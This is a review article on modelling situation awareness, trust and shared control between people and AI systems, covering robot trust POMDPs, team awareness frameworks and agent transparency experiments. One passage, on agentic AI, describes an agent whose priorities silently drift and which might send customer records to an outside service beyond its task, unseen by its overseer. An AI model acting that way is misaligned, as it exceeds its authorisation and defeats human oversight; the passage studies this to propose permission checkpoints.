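# Modelling Two-Way Situation Awareness, Trust and Shared Control Between Humans and AI Systems

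## The modelling problem and its basic terms

Models of two-way situation awareness, trust and shared control describe how a person and an AI system work on the same task when neither has a full view of the other. They represent what each side knows about the situation, how far each can rely on the other, and who decides and acts. Most of the vocabulary comes from human factors, the study of people working with machines, and much of the mathematics comes from robotics. The term "two-way", or "bidirectional", distinguishes these models from older ones, in which the person monitored the machine and only the person had awareness and trust.

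Clearing a table with a robot involves most of the modelling problem. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a person and a robot arm clear three water bottles, a fish can and a wine glass. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or takes the object herself. In one of the paper's studies, the robot could handle every object, but newcomers stopped it from taking the wine glass because they were afraid it would drop it. The person does not know whether the robot can lift the glass, and the robot cannot determine in advance whether she will step in.

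The researchers assigned points to each outcome. A glass earns 3 points if the robot clears it, loses 9 if the robot drops it, and earns nothing if the person takes it herself. If she thinks the robot will succeed with probability p, she expects 3p − 9(1 − p) = 12p − 9 points from letting it try, so on points alone she should let it try only when p is above 0.75. The fish can earns 2 points or loses 4, so the threshold is two thirds. A sealed bottle earns 1 point and loses nothing if it falls, so she may as well let the robot try.

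Her estimate of the robot therefore matters a good deal. The robot's estimate of her matters too, because even a robot that would never drop the glass earns nothing from it if she steps in. The set-up leaves out the chance that she drops something herself, because every intervention earns exactly zero. The robot therefore doesn't need to judge her abilities, as it would if she were tired or had wet hands.

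*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report on research needs, concludes that people and AI systems will both need up-to-date models of the world, of themselves and of each other. In the report, a machine's self-awareness means only that it tracks its own performance and limits, not that it is conscious. With trust added, the table-clearing job needs the following.

| | Held by the person | Held by the robot |
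|---|---|---|
| The world | which objects remain, which would break | where the objects are and what they are |
| Itself or herself | whether she could reach the glass in time | how often its grip fails on a thin stem |
| The other | what the robot is reaching for, what it can lift | whether she is watching, how ready she is to step in |
| Trust | willingness to leave the glass to the robot | estimate of how safely she would carry the glass |

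A rule for authority belongs in neither column because it describes a relation between the human and the AI system. It sets who may stop whom and whose choice stands when they disagree.

### From one direction to two

For decades researchers studied only the person's trust in and awareness of the machine. The autopilots in their studies had no estimate of the pilot, and researchers saw no need for one. Their subject was supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automatic system, watches it run and takes over when something goes wrong. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how Thomas Sheridan argued as early as 1975 that trust might mediate between people and automation much as it does between people, and how later laboratory work showed that operators tend to use the automation they trust and reject the automation they do not. In aviation the main concern was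 situation awareness. Pew, in a 1994 introduction to the concept, called the term the buzzword of the decade and noted the allegation that extensive automation was taking situation awareness away from crews.

Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, explains that AI systems, unlike older computing systems, can sense a user's physiological state, behaviour and likely intentions, and can start an action without an instruction. These two abilities make the machine's awareness of the user part of the modelling problem. A machine that acts only on command doesn't need this awareness, because the user has already chosen when it should act, but a machine that starts actions on its own has to assess whether the user is ready, busy or about to do the same thing. Xu therefore describes awareness, trust and tasks as running both ways, and some theorists treat the human and machine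 as a single "joint cognitive system".

Xu's comparison is conceptual and does not establish how much a machine benefits from monitoring its user. In 2022 the National Academies committee still listed as an open research question whether an AI system itself performs better when it is aware of its operator's state.

### Situation awareness

Mica Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness (SA) remains the usual starting point. It has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of the surroundings, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future. At the table, the person sees the gripper close on the stem of the glass (level 1), realises that it has closed too high (level 2), and expects the glass to tip when the arm swings round (level 3). Someone who reaches only level 1 will react too late, even if they have seen every relevant element.

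SA also differs from background knowledge. In human factors, a mental model is a fairly stable understanding of how something works, such as how this type of gripper handles thin objects. SA is a person's understanding of the current situation, which they build with the help of that model and have to keep updating.

Pew pointed out that nobody can judge a crew's SA without a standard, and proposed two. The ideal is the awareness that experts, working at leisure or after the fact, would say the situation called for. The achievable ideal is the part of this that a crew could actually have obtained, given well-designed sources of information and ordinary human limits. An observer has to infer the crew's actual SA from measurements. Distinguishing these three matters for assigning blame as well as for design. For example, if nothing at the table shows how firmly the robot grips, the person's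 ignorance of the grip isn't due to inattention.

Pew also reported a sceptical view, that SA is like the emperor's new clothes and that researchers who pursue it actually want good performance. Pew himself doubted that anyone could define SA apart from the demands of a particular situation, but thought there might be general skills in meeting those demands. In support of SA, the National Academies cite a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which SA predicted performance. That is a respectable number, but it doesn't show how often researchers looked for a link and found none.

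Describing a team requires two further terms. Endsley defines team SA as the degree to which every member has the awareness that their own responsibilities require. A ship's crew has poor team SA if the navigator knows about a rock but the helmsman does not. Shared SA is the degree to which members hold the same picture of the things that several of them need to know. The robot needs precise joint angles and the person does not, so their pictures may differ widely while team SA is excellent. But both need to know which object comes next, and if they disagree on that, their hands may collide. They can also agree and both be wrong, for example if they both take a cracked glass for a sound one.

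Such mismatches can arise more easily in human-AI teams than in human teams. As the committee observed, people and AI systems gather information through very different sensors and will probably interpret it with quite different mental models.

### Trust and reliance

The most widely used definition of trust comes from organisational research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define it as a party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something important to the trusting party, whether or not that party can monitor or control the other. Lee and See instead define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation marked by uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape this attitude, which shapes the intention to use the machine, which in turn leads to reliance, a behaviour.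 Below, "human trust" means a person's willingness to rely on an AI system under risk. This is closer to Mayer and colleagues' definition, but Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance is worth keeping.

It is worth keeping because each step in that chain does not always lead to the next. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. The person at the table may trust the robot completely and still pick up the glass herself because it is next to her elbow. A robot that observes only her hand movement can easily infer, wrongly, that she does not trust it.

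Trust can also be too high or too low. Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and the automation's actual capabilities. Overtrust exceeds those capabilities and tends to produce misuse, in which people rely on a machine when they should not. When trust falls short of them, the resulting distrust tends to produce disuse, in which people reject help that would have worked. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers.

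The points in the table show how much the team loses from such errors. If the robot clears the glass safely 95% of the time but the person puts its chances at 0.6, she steps in and the team forgoes an average of 12 × 0.95 − 9 = 2.4 points. If the robot succeeds only 10% of the time but she puts its chances at 0.8, she lets it proceed and the team loses an average of 7.8 points. Miscalibration doesn't always lose points. If she says 0.8 and the truth is 0.95, she still acts correctly because both figures are above the threshold of 0.75. Someone who says 0.7 will leave the fish can to the robot but take the glass herself, so a single observed choice is a poor guide to how much she trusts it.

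Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. A person has poor resolution if they trust a robot that fails half the time about as much as one that hardly ever fails. Specificity is how narrowly trust is directed. A person whose trust has high functional specificity judges the robot separately on handling bottles and handling stemware, while someone whose trust has low specificity trusts or distrusts the robot as a whole.

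Machine trust is an AI system's estimate of how far it can rely on a person for a given task. Robotics papers often call this artificial trust and call human trust natural trust. Despite the shared word, the two are not equivalent, because a machine can make this estimate without having an attitude or a sense of being vulnerable.

### Authority, control and responsibility

Awareness and trust don't determine who decides what happens. Decision authority is the right to make that decision. Control is the actual shaping of events, and it lies with whoever moves the glass. Responsibility means being answerable for the result. At the table, the robot has control while its arm moves. The person has decision authority because she may take any object and the robot has no action that overrules her. If the glass breaks, its owner will hold her or the company that sold the robot responsible, rather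 than the robot.

Designers try to keep capability, authority, control and responsibility in proportion. *Beyond Levels of Automation* (2024), a paper on cooperative systems, stresses consistency between the four. A common failure is to hold someone responsible for a machine that she has the authority to stop but not enough time to stop.

In shared control, a person and a machine shape the same action at the same time, as when both are holding the glass. In deferral, the AI system passes a choice to the person instead of making it. Neither arrangement implies that the person and the machine have equal standing, and neither does the word "team". Xu insists that people should keep final authority even where awareness and trust are two-way. That is a recommendation about design, and a model can also represent a machine that briefly has final authority, as an automatic emergency brake does.

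### Beliefs and decision processes

A robot has no direct reading of a person's trust. It can keep a belief instead, which in this literature means a probability distribution over something that an agent cannot observe, and revise it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have either high or low trust, and that the robot starts with a probability of 0.4 that this person's trust is high. A high-trust person leaves the fish can to the robot nine times in ten, a low-trust person three times in ten. The robot reaches for the can and she stays put. The new probability of high trust is

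(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36 / 0.54 ≈ 0.67.

If she had stepped in, the belief would have fallen to 0.04 / 0.46, or about 0.09. The belief changes more when the two types of people behave more differently. Nearly everyone leaves a plastic bottle to the robot, so the belief barely changes when she does too.

To choose actions, the robot needs a model of their effects. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and the actions taken, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything relevant to the next one, so the model can ignore earlier history. A solution is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state, and the best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards. Modellers often multiply rewards by a discount factor slightly below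 1 for each step of delay; Chen and colleagues used 0.99.

People do not fit this scheme well, because what the person does at the glass may depend on everything she has seen the robot do, a history that grows with each step. Chen and colleagues use trust to summarise this history, so the state consists of the objects on the table, which the robot can see, and her trust, which it cannot. This is a strong simplification, since two people with the same trust behave alike in the model whatever each has been through. The model is now a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is an MDP in which part of the state is hidden. Its policy assigns an action to each combination of visible state and the robot's belief about her trust.

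The belief in such a model changes for two reasons: her behaviour reveals something about her trust, and the robot's performance alters it. In one line,

new belief(θ′) ∝ Σ p(θ′ | θ, outcome) × P(her action | θ) × old belief(θ),

where θ is her trust before the step, θ′ her trust after it, and the sum runs over all values of θ.

Another invented example shows why the change in trust matters. Suppose everyone lets the robot move the bottles, and each bottle it lifts safely turns a low-trust person into a high-trust one with probability 0.3, while high trust stays high. At the glass, a high-trust person lets the robot proceed with probability 0.8 and a low-trust person with probability 0.2. If a robot that never drops anything goes for the glass first, its expected score for the glass is 3 × (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 1.32 points. If it clears the three bottles first, the probability of high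 trust rises from 0.4 to 0.79, and the expected score for the glass rises to about 2.03. For a planner that treated trust as fixed, waiting would have no benefit, and with any discount on later rewards it would go for the glass first. The robot that Chen and colleagues tested with a trust model did start with the bottles.

The same structure applies to other tasks. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), the robot again cannot observe the person's trust, and the person may take over. Her trust changes with how the robot handles incidents along the way.

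The hidden quantity in both models, the person's trust, is partly a belief about what the robot can do. A robot that tracks it holds a belief about a belief. This is a simple case of theory of mind, a model of what another agent knows, wants and believes, including what it believes about oneself. The nesting can go further, since the person may also wonder what the robot believes about her and step in just to show that she is paying attention. Each layer adds unknowns to estimate and requires more computation, so modellers have to limit the nesting, and the two models described here stop at the person's trust.

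## Frameworks that treat the human and the AI as one system

Anyone building a model like the one for the table-clearing robot first has to choose its variables: whose awareness it represents, what that awareness is about, and which exchanges between person and machine it includes. Conceptual frameworks from human factors guide these choices. They consist of named parts connected by arrows, with hardly any equations, and most of the frameworks below treat the person and the AI system as a single unit of analysis.

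Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, describe a driving case that can be used to compare the frameworks. A car keeps its own speed and distance while the driver watches a film. The software detects a hazard and warns her with lights and sounds, but she is watching and listening to the film and doesn't notice the warning at first. She eventually notices it and takes over. Suppose the hazard is a lorry stopped in her lane.

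### Shared and distributed awareness

Endsley's account starts from the individual team members. An analyst lists what each member must perceive, understand and project for its own role, picks out the items that several members need, and checks who has them. Both the driver and the car need to register that a lorry is blocking the lane and that the driver will have to steer. The car has both items and she has neither, so their shared SA is poor. Their team SA is also poor, partly because the car has no information that the driver's eyes and ears are busy. In the original account, all members were people and machines were only devices, so treating the car as a member extends the account.

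*Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) proposes a theory of distributed SA based on interactions between human and non-human agents. On this view, awareness belongs to the whole system of driver, software, sensors and warning lights. Each part has its own picture of the situation, and these pictures have to be compatible, meaning that each part can use what its neighbours pass on. A forerunner of the theory, *Distributed situational awareness* (2005), argues that sharing is not always desirable, because agents have different purposes. The driver, for example, has no use for the lorry's distance to the nearest centimetre. Theorists call the awareness that agents do exchange "transactive SA". In the car, awareness of the lorry was present in the system from the moment the sensors detected it, but the exchange with the driver failed.

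The two accounts are closer than their names suggest, since Endsley asks for the same picture only of the items that members have in common. They disagree about how members must understand those items. Endsley wants the driver and the car to understand the lorry in the same way. A distributed-SA theorist accepts that the software can treat the lorry as an obstacle with no planned path around it while the driver treats it as a reason to brake, provided that the resulting actions are compatible.

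They also disagree about where a failure lies. *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015), which defends the distributed approach, argues that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. An investigator who accepts this will ask why the warning used sight and hearing, the same senses a film occupies, and will spend less time on the driver's inattention. But Endsley's account can lead to the same question, because she and Jones include the devices through which members share information among their four supports for shared SA, along with information requirements, mechanisms such as shared mental models, and team processes such as a clear division of tasks. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley replied that the published criticisms of her model rest on misreadings.

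The distributed account is harder for a modeller to apply because it requires judging whether two agents' pictures of the situation are compatible, which depends on what each agent will do with its own picture. Checking whether the pictures match only requires comparing them item by item.

### The National Academies' three situation models

*Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022), a chapter of a National Academies committee report, keeps Endsley's definitions and describes three situation models that the human and the AI must each keep up to date: one of the task environment, one of the teammate and one of the self.

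The task-environment model covers the current goals, plans and progress, who is doing what, and which mode each machine is in. The division of labour used to be stable enough for an operator to learn it once, as part of a mental model. When tasks pass between the human and the AI during the work, the division becomes part of the situation that both have to track. For example, a driver who looks up from a film and doesn't know whether she or the car is steering has a gap in this model.

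The person's teammate model covers how reliable the AI system is in the present conditions, and the AI system's teammate model covers the person's state. Each also has a self-model, which covers its own capacity. A person who notices her fatigue can hand over a task, and an AI system that tracks its limits can request help or give its output a suitable confidence level.

A driver and a car therefore have six models between them, and the committee adds that each member's model of itself may need to agree with its teammate's model of it. Suppose the software correctly registers that it can't steer round the lorry, but the driver believes it can. The car's model of itself then conflicts with the driver's model of the car. Checking only each member's awareness of the road would miss this conflict.

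### Joint cognitive systems

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods developed the theory of joint cognitive systems, in which people and machines form one system that does the cognitive work. In *Applying HCAI in Developing Effective Human-AI Teaming*, Xu and Gao (2024) combine this theory with Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and the computer-science idea of an agent, a program that acts with some autonomy.

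Xu and Gao's framework has two cognitive agents, one human and one artificial. The human agent works through Endsley's three levels of situation awareness in two directions. New data can change what the person is trying to do, and her goals can change which data she looks for. Memory, experience and knowledge feed into all three levels. The AI agent has the same architecture. A cognitive interface connects the two agents through channels such as speech, vision and touch, and they use it to maintain shared awareness, tasks, goals, trust, decisions and control. The human has ultimate authority over the system.

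Xu and Gao treat the two agents as one system, so they expect its performance to depend on how well the agents work together as well as on how good each one is. A more accurate hazard detector would not help the driver with the film if its warnings still failed to reach her. They also criticise the standard six-level classification of driving automation because it describes what the car can do and assigns each function to either the driver or the car. They propose flexible co-driving in which the human leads, at least up to level 4. Even in a fully automated car, they want a person to have final control in an emergency, for instance by remote link.

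The framework is more useful as a list of parts than as an explanation of how they work. Xu and Gao include trust and control among the things the agents share, but they don't specify how either one changes. The framework also assumes that the AI agent has the same architecture as the human. This makes the two easy to compare on paper, but a driving system may go straight from camera images to steering commands, with no separate stage that corresponds to understanding.

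The driver has ultimate authority over what the car does at the lorry, but she can't exercise it until she notices the warning. The later discussion of who decides covers what laws and aviation rules require of final authority.

### Agent Teaming Situation Awareness

Gao and Xu also helped develop the ATSA framework, which adds a process that the joint-system framework does not specify. It describes awareness as a cycle, following the psychologist Ulric Neisser. In Neisser's perceptual cycle, a person's mental model directs where they look, what they find changes the model, and the changed model directs where they look next. Gao and colleagues give the human and the AI system one such cycle each, and include actions that change the world as well as actions that gather information about it. They describe the team as a third cycle of the same form, in which teaming understanding replaces the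 mental model, teaming control replaces action, and the world is the one both members act on.

In the individual cycles, only the active part of a mental model counts as SA. While the driver watches the film, her knowledge of how to brake for a lorry is inactive, so it isn't part of her SA. The AI system's cycle differs because engineers can alter its model and its actions even after deployment. Gao and colleagues use the cycle to distinguish autonomy, the capability of the system's mental model, from automation, its capability to act, because the two are often confused. A factory robot that repeats one weld perfectly would have a lot of automation but very little autonomy.

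The transactive part connects the individual cycles to the team's. It contains whatever members pass from their own models and actions to the team, and whatever passes back. To use it well, members need to know who knows what. Gao and colleagues consider this part more critical to the team process than either individual cycle.

Teaming understanding, the mental product of these exchanges, has three dimensions:

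- Its content covers the team, the task and communication, or who, what and how.
- Its process follows Endsley's three levels, since members may have perceived something together without yet having understood it.
- Its state is the priority of each item, from the focus of attention down through active memory to inactive long-term memory. People can give high priority to only a few items at once, while an AI system can reorder its priorities more freely.

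Teaming control is the behavioural side. It starts with whether the AI makes up for the human's weaknesses, the human for the AI's, or each for the other's. This shapes the allocation of functions, and Gao and colleagues borrow five modes of allocation from Jean-Michel Hoc. In perception mode, the machine only enhances what the person perceives. In mutual control, it checks the person's behaviour against a standard, and in shared control, both act on the same variable at once. In function delegation, the machine takes over one function, and in full automation, the person does not need to intervene.

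The cycle starts in the world and changes it. The world includes the road, the lorry and the car's displays, and each agent also samples or changes a part of it that the other does not.

In the driving case, control is in function delegation mode while the film plays. The driver and the car agree about the team and the task but not about communication, because the software has no information that the film occupies her sight and hearing. The warning is an attempt to pass the active part of the software's model to her, and it fails because road information is a low priority for her. By the time she notices, the software may have moved from perceiving the hazard to understanding it or projecting what comes next, and it can pass this on through a head-up display or a voice. She takes the wheel, but control stays in shared mode for a while because people need time to regain awareness of the situation.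 Once both have confirmed that the hazard is past, control returns to function delegation mode.

A single pass through the cycle produces coordination, which an unexpected event can easily disrupt. Over many passes, the members learn about each other, develop trust, and can begin to cooperate and collaborate. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that critics might object that the framework has no separate part for trust. They respond that social factors such as trust can affect both understanding and control, and leave adding these factors to future work.

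### What researchers have measured

The idea of shared awareness has the most direct support. It predicts that teams perform better when members have the awareness their roles require and agree on the common items. The National Academies committee cites five studies in which overall team SA predicted team performance and four in which shared SA did, with one study in both groups. But the committee says the underlying models and methods came from research on human teams, and it remains unclear whether the results apply to teams in which one member is software. The committee lists how much shared SA people need with AI systems as a research question.

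Evidence for distributed SA is more descriptive. *Distributed situation awareness in an Airborne Warning and Control System* (2008) mapped awareness as networks aboard a military surveillance aircraft and found that its nature and its distribution across agents changed with the phase of the air battle. This fits the theory but doesn't show that compatible pictures of the situation serve a crew better than shared ones. Testing that would require varying how much of the picture crew members share while keeping the task the same.

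ATSA makes bolder predictions. Gao and colleagues claim that team performance will hold up however much the process changes or deteriorates, as long as teaming understanding and teaming control remain good. Testing this would require measuring teaming control separately from team performance, since otherwise the claim is nearly true by definition. Gao and colleagues consider putting an obstacle in the team's way and scoring how members notice it and coordinate their response, but this mixes awareness with performance. They also consider freezing the task midway and asking members what they perceive, understand and expect, which keeps the two separate but covers only a small part of teaming understanding.

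They also predict that more awareness is not always better. A member that only supports the other may need less awareness than an equal partner would, because keeping up with everything takes time and attention. This prediction is useful because an experiment could refute it by giving the supporting member more information and finding that the team does no worse.

In 2023 no such tests supported the framework. *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a review of the group's own work, reports that driving studies validated the group's frameworks. In one study, a display showed drivers what the car was perceiving, understanding and predicting. Better team understanding helped drivers adjust their trust, so they could vary their reliance on the car with conditions such as traffic density. This supports a link between displayed awareness and trust, but it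 doesn't favour ATSA over its rivals, because a designer could have derived the same display from Endsley's three levels alone. The review calls for large longitudinal and cross-cultural studies to establish where the frameworks apply.

Supporters of human-AI teams also hope that the team will outperform either member alone. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that human-AI combinations did not, on average, outperform the better of the human and the AI working alone. Combinations did produce gains in content creation, but gains in decision-making were smaller. The paper also cites a study by Demir and colleagues (2017) in which human-AI teams matched non-expert human teams but not expert ones. Both results concern AI systems older than today's. They show that pairing a person with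 an AI system is not enough to produce a gain, but they don't refute the joint-system view, which predicts poor results when the two work together badly.

### Teammate or tool

Researchers disagree about whether to call an AI system a teammate. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers "super tools" as a guide for designers. Xu and Gao report objections that the teammate metaphor may lead people to lose control of AI systems and that current AI lacks the abilities of a real teammate. Shneiderman also rejects the older ten-step scale of automation, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the human. Gao and colleagues explain that the scale assumes more automation means less human involvement. Shneiderman instead treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, so a design can score high on both. An example would be a car that holds its lane precisely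 and yields to the driver as soon as they touch the brake.

Defenders of the metaphor reply that a team doesn't require equality, since human teams have captains. According to the National Academies report, treating an AI system as a teammate doesn't make it a person's equal in agency, capability, responsibility or authority. Defenders also argue that the metaphor lets designers draw on more than thirty years of research on teamwork. Xu and Gao concede that AI systems in 2024 were far from meeting the criteria for effective teammates, but they think the criteria are worth aiming for. O'Neill and colleagues offer one of the more precise definitions, which requires that people regard the agent as an independent entity with considerable power to decide, and that its role and the human roles depend on each other.

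Both sides want people to keep final control, so they disagree mostly about how the words "tool" and "teammate" affect designers and users. The tool side has a point about accountability. In applying their framework to cars, Xu and Gao write of "shared responsibilities" between driver and vehicle, although the vehicle can't be held accountable for a crash. A driver who takes the phrase literally may feel less accountable than she is. The teammate side is stronger on what a model should contain. A braking assistant that tracks the driver's gaze has a teammate model in the committee's sense, even if its makers call it a tool, and a designer who thinks only of tools may never consider giving it one. Gao and colleagues in fact use Shneiderman's two dimensions within ATSA, relating an agent's level of control to the part of the world that it alone samples or changes.

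### Agents that set their own course

All of these frameworks assume that members learn through interaction to understand each other well enough to work together. This is easier when the way the machine chooses actions does not change. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extends team SA to agents built on large language models by giving the AI system its own three levels of SA alongside the human's. It adds role specification, which gives every member a clear task, and role fluidity, which lets members exchange tasks when circumstances change.

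A year later, the same four researchers examined the limits of that extension in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which argues that agents with open-ended plans are uncertain in three ways. People can't know in advance which steps an agent will take, its fluent output may be poorly supported by evidence, and it may change between jobs through a model update, new tools or accumulated memory. Human colleagues are unpredictable too, but shared norms and accountability constrain them in ways that don't apply to software.

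Lou and colleagues conclude that the three levels still apply, but to different things. A person working with such an agent has to notice when its plan changes direction, understand how it has divided up the task, and anticipate where it is heading and what it will prioritise. For anticipation, they introduce "projection congruence", the degree to which the human and the AI anticipate similar futures and give competing objectives similar weight. They want researchers to compare whole distributions of expected outcomes, and they illustrate why with an invented example in which an agent is cleaning up a company's customer database.

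| What the agent will do | Probability in the person's view | Probability in the agent's projection |
|---|---|---|
| Only merge duplicate records | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Merge duplicates and delete old records | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Send the records to an outside service for checking | 0 | 0.2 |

Both sides consider the first outcome the most likely, so comparing only their top predictions would show perfect agreement. One measure of overlap is the sum of the smaller number in each row, which is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.7. The remaining 0.3 includes a one-in-five chance of an outcome the person hasn't considered. Lou and colleagues leave the choice of measure open, but a full measure would also have to compare how the two sides weigh priorities against each other, such as accuracy against privacy.

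Lou and colleagues are more doubtful that repeated interaction brings the person and the agent closer together. The agent may revise its plan faster than the person can follow, and an early misunderstanding can then shape every later step. Because the person's feedback responds to the agent's earlier output, the two may settle on a consistent but mistaken view. Corrections can also become outdated, which they call "corrective obsolescence". If the person teaches the agent to favour accuracy and the agent's priorities later change, the person's understanding of the agent will be out of date, even though it was once correct.

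A related problem, "oversight decoupling", arises when the person and the agent agree on the state of the task but she can't see how the agent's way of choosing actions has changed. In the database example, she may get accurate hourly progress reports without knowing that the agent now puts speed ahead of privacy. Better awareness of the task won't solve this, so Lou and colleagues recommend fixed checkpoints where the agent needs new permission before it goes beyond the original task, commits resources irreversibly, or passes work to outside tools or systems. The third checkpoint would catch the transfer of the customer records.

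The 2026 paper is a commentary and presents no new data. Some of its support comes from studies in which early advice from algorithms anchored people's later judgement, and a single piece of advice differs a good deal from a plan that runs for days. Researchers could still test its main claim by measuring projection congruence repeatedly over a long task to see whether it rises, drifts or oscillates. They would need access to both the person's and the agent's projections, but Lou and colleagues point out that many large models don't expose their internal states in a form that people can readily interpret.

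## What the human knows about the AI

Suppose an operator supervises several drones with the help of a planning agent, a program that proposes which vehicle should do which job. The agent ignores fog when it estimates travel times, and it has just proposed a route through a fog bank. The operator needs to know both facts to expect the drone to arrive late. Her lasting mental model of the agent includes the fact that it ignores fog, and her current situation model includes the fact that this route crosses fog.

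An error in either model can lead to the same surprise, so the operator can't tell from a late drone which one was wrong. An operator who has missed the fog needs a better map, but one who wrongly thinks the agent has already allowed for fog will still approve the route with a better map. A mental model can also be too coarse. An operator who concludes from two late arrivals that the agent is unreliable in all bad weather may reject its sound plans on rainy days.

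*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviews Lyons's list of what a robot should convey to its operator. The list includes the robot's purpose and how it makes decisions, which rarely change, and its progress on the task and what it senses around it, which change constantly. In one of Lyons's examples, a robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. An operator who knows this can discount the robot's findings when she learns that someone has compromised the sensors.

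Instructions can shape a person's mental model of an AI system before the work starts. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, told some participants in a simulated ship-collision task which attributes an imperfect decision aid used to make its recommendations. These participants followed the aid more and performed better. This is encouraging, but people who follow a usually correct aid more often would score higher even if they understood it no better.

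### The agent transparency model

Most of the experiments below draw on the Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Boyce and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. (This is Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory, not the Chen of the table-clearing study.) The model sorts what an agent can show its operator into three levels that mirror Endsley's:

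- Level 1 covers the agent's goals, current state and proposed actions. For example, a drone will search the northern sector for a missing boat.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered. The drone is the fastest vehicle available and has enough fuel.
- Level 3 covers projected outcomes and their uncertainty. The drone should arrive in eight minutes, but fog may slow it down.

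Unlike Endsley's levels, which build on one another, the SAT levels are independent, so a designer can leave one out. Bhaskara notes that an operator with little time may need only the proposed action and its likely result.

The levels describe what an agent displays, not what the operator takes in. The literature tends not to distinguish the two. Bhaskara, for example, defines transparency as the operator's awareness of the agent's behaviour, reliability and intention, so a transparent agent is by definition one that people understand. If transparency instead means the information on the screen, experiments can test whether it improves understanding.

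*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) makes the model two-way. The person also shares goals, reasoning and projections with the agent, and each side makes clear what it is contributing to their common tasks. For example, an agent might reveal that it planned a route around three constraints. An operator with intelligence reports that the agent lacks could then tell it to ignore one of them. Without the level 2 information, she might never realise that an unimportant constraint was shaping the plan.

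The 2018 version also links the levels through loops. If a vehicle chooses to drive to a tree, it stops projecting that it will arrive at a nearby sign. An obstacle on the way changes the vehicle's projection, and if the vehicle fails to reach the tree, it has to choose a new plan. The operator therefore has to keep up with changes at all three levels.

The two-way version was untested when it appeared, since the experiments behind it varied only what the agent showed the person. Gao and colleagues object that it leaves out the shared mental models on which transparency's benefits depend. For example, a display that mentions sensor coverage is of little use to someone who doesn't know what sensor coverage affects.

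### Measuring what a person knows

Testing a display requires measuring what the operator knows. The National Academies committee found shared mental models hard to measure objectively, but considered objective measures of SA well developed. The best known is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the participant can't predict, blanks the screens and asks where the drone is, why the agent chose it and when it will arrive. The score is the share of answers that match the state of the simulation. SAGAT needs a task that can be paused, so it suits simulators better than real flights. It also depends on memory, so an operator who knows where to find the fuel level on her screen but hasn't memorised it gets no credit.

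Real-time probes avoid both problems. In the Situation Present Assessment Method, the experimenter asks a question and times the answer while the task continues and the displays stay visible. Someone who knows the answer, or where to look, will reply quickly. But the question adds to their work, and a slow reply may mean that they were busy rather than unaware.

Self-ratings are the cheapest option. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique asks people to rate the demands on their attention, the attention they had to spare, and their understanding. It then computes

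SA = understanding − (demand − supply).

An operator who gives 15 for understanding, 12 for demand and 20 for supply scores 15 − (12 − 20) = 23. She scores 23 whether or not she noticed the fog, because no item refers to the actual situation and she can't mark herself down for something she doesn't know she missed. Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis, *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness*, concerns this gap between self-rated and actual awareness. Self-ratings are still worth collecting as a measure of confidence, since an operator who feels sure of the situation is less likely to check it.

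### Experiments with planning displays

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had college students direct unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second. Every student completed eight missions with the basic plans alone, eight with the agent's reasoning added, and eight with both reasoning and uncertainty. The top recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information such as the commander's intent, so a student who always accepted it would have been right 62.5% of the time.

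Bhaskara reports that students accepted 87% of correct recommendations when they saw the AI's reasoning, an improvement of 11% over the basic display. Adding uncertainty information brought the rate to 89%, which wasn't a reliable difference. Overall performance was still best when the display showed everything, so the uncertainty information probably helped students reject bad plans. Their trust also rose, but workload and response time did not.

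*Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar study that separated uncertainty from the other projections. People again performed best with the fullest display, but this time they took longer to respond. Trust in the agent's ability to analyse information rose with transparency, but Stowers and colleagues warned that showing uncertainty might reduce usability and trust. Bhaskara could not tell from their first report whether the performance differences were statistically significant.

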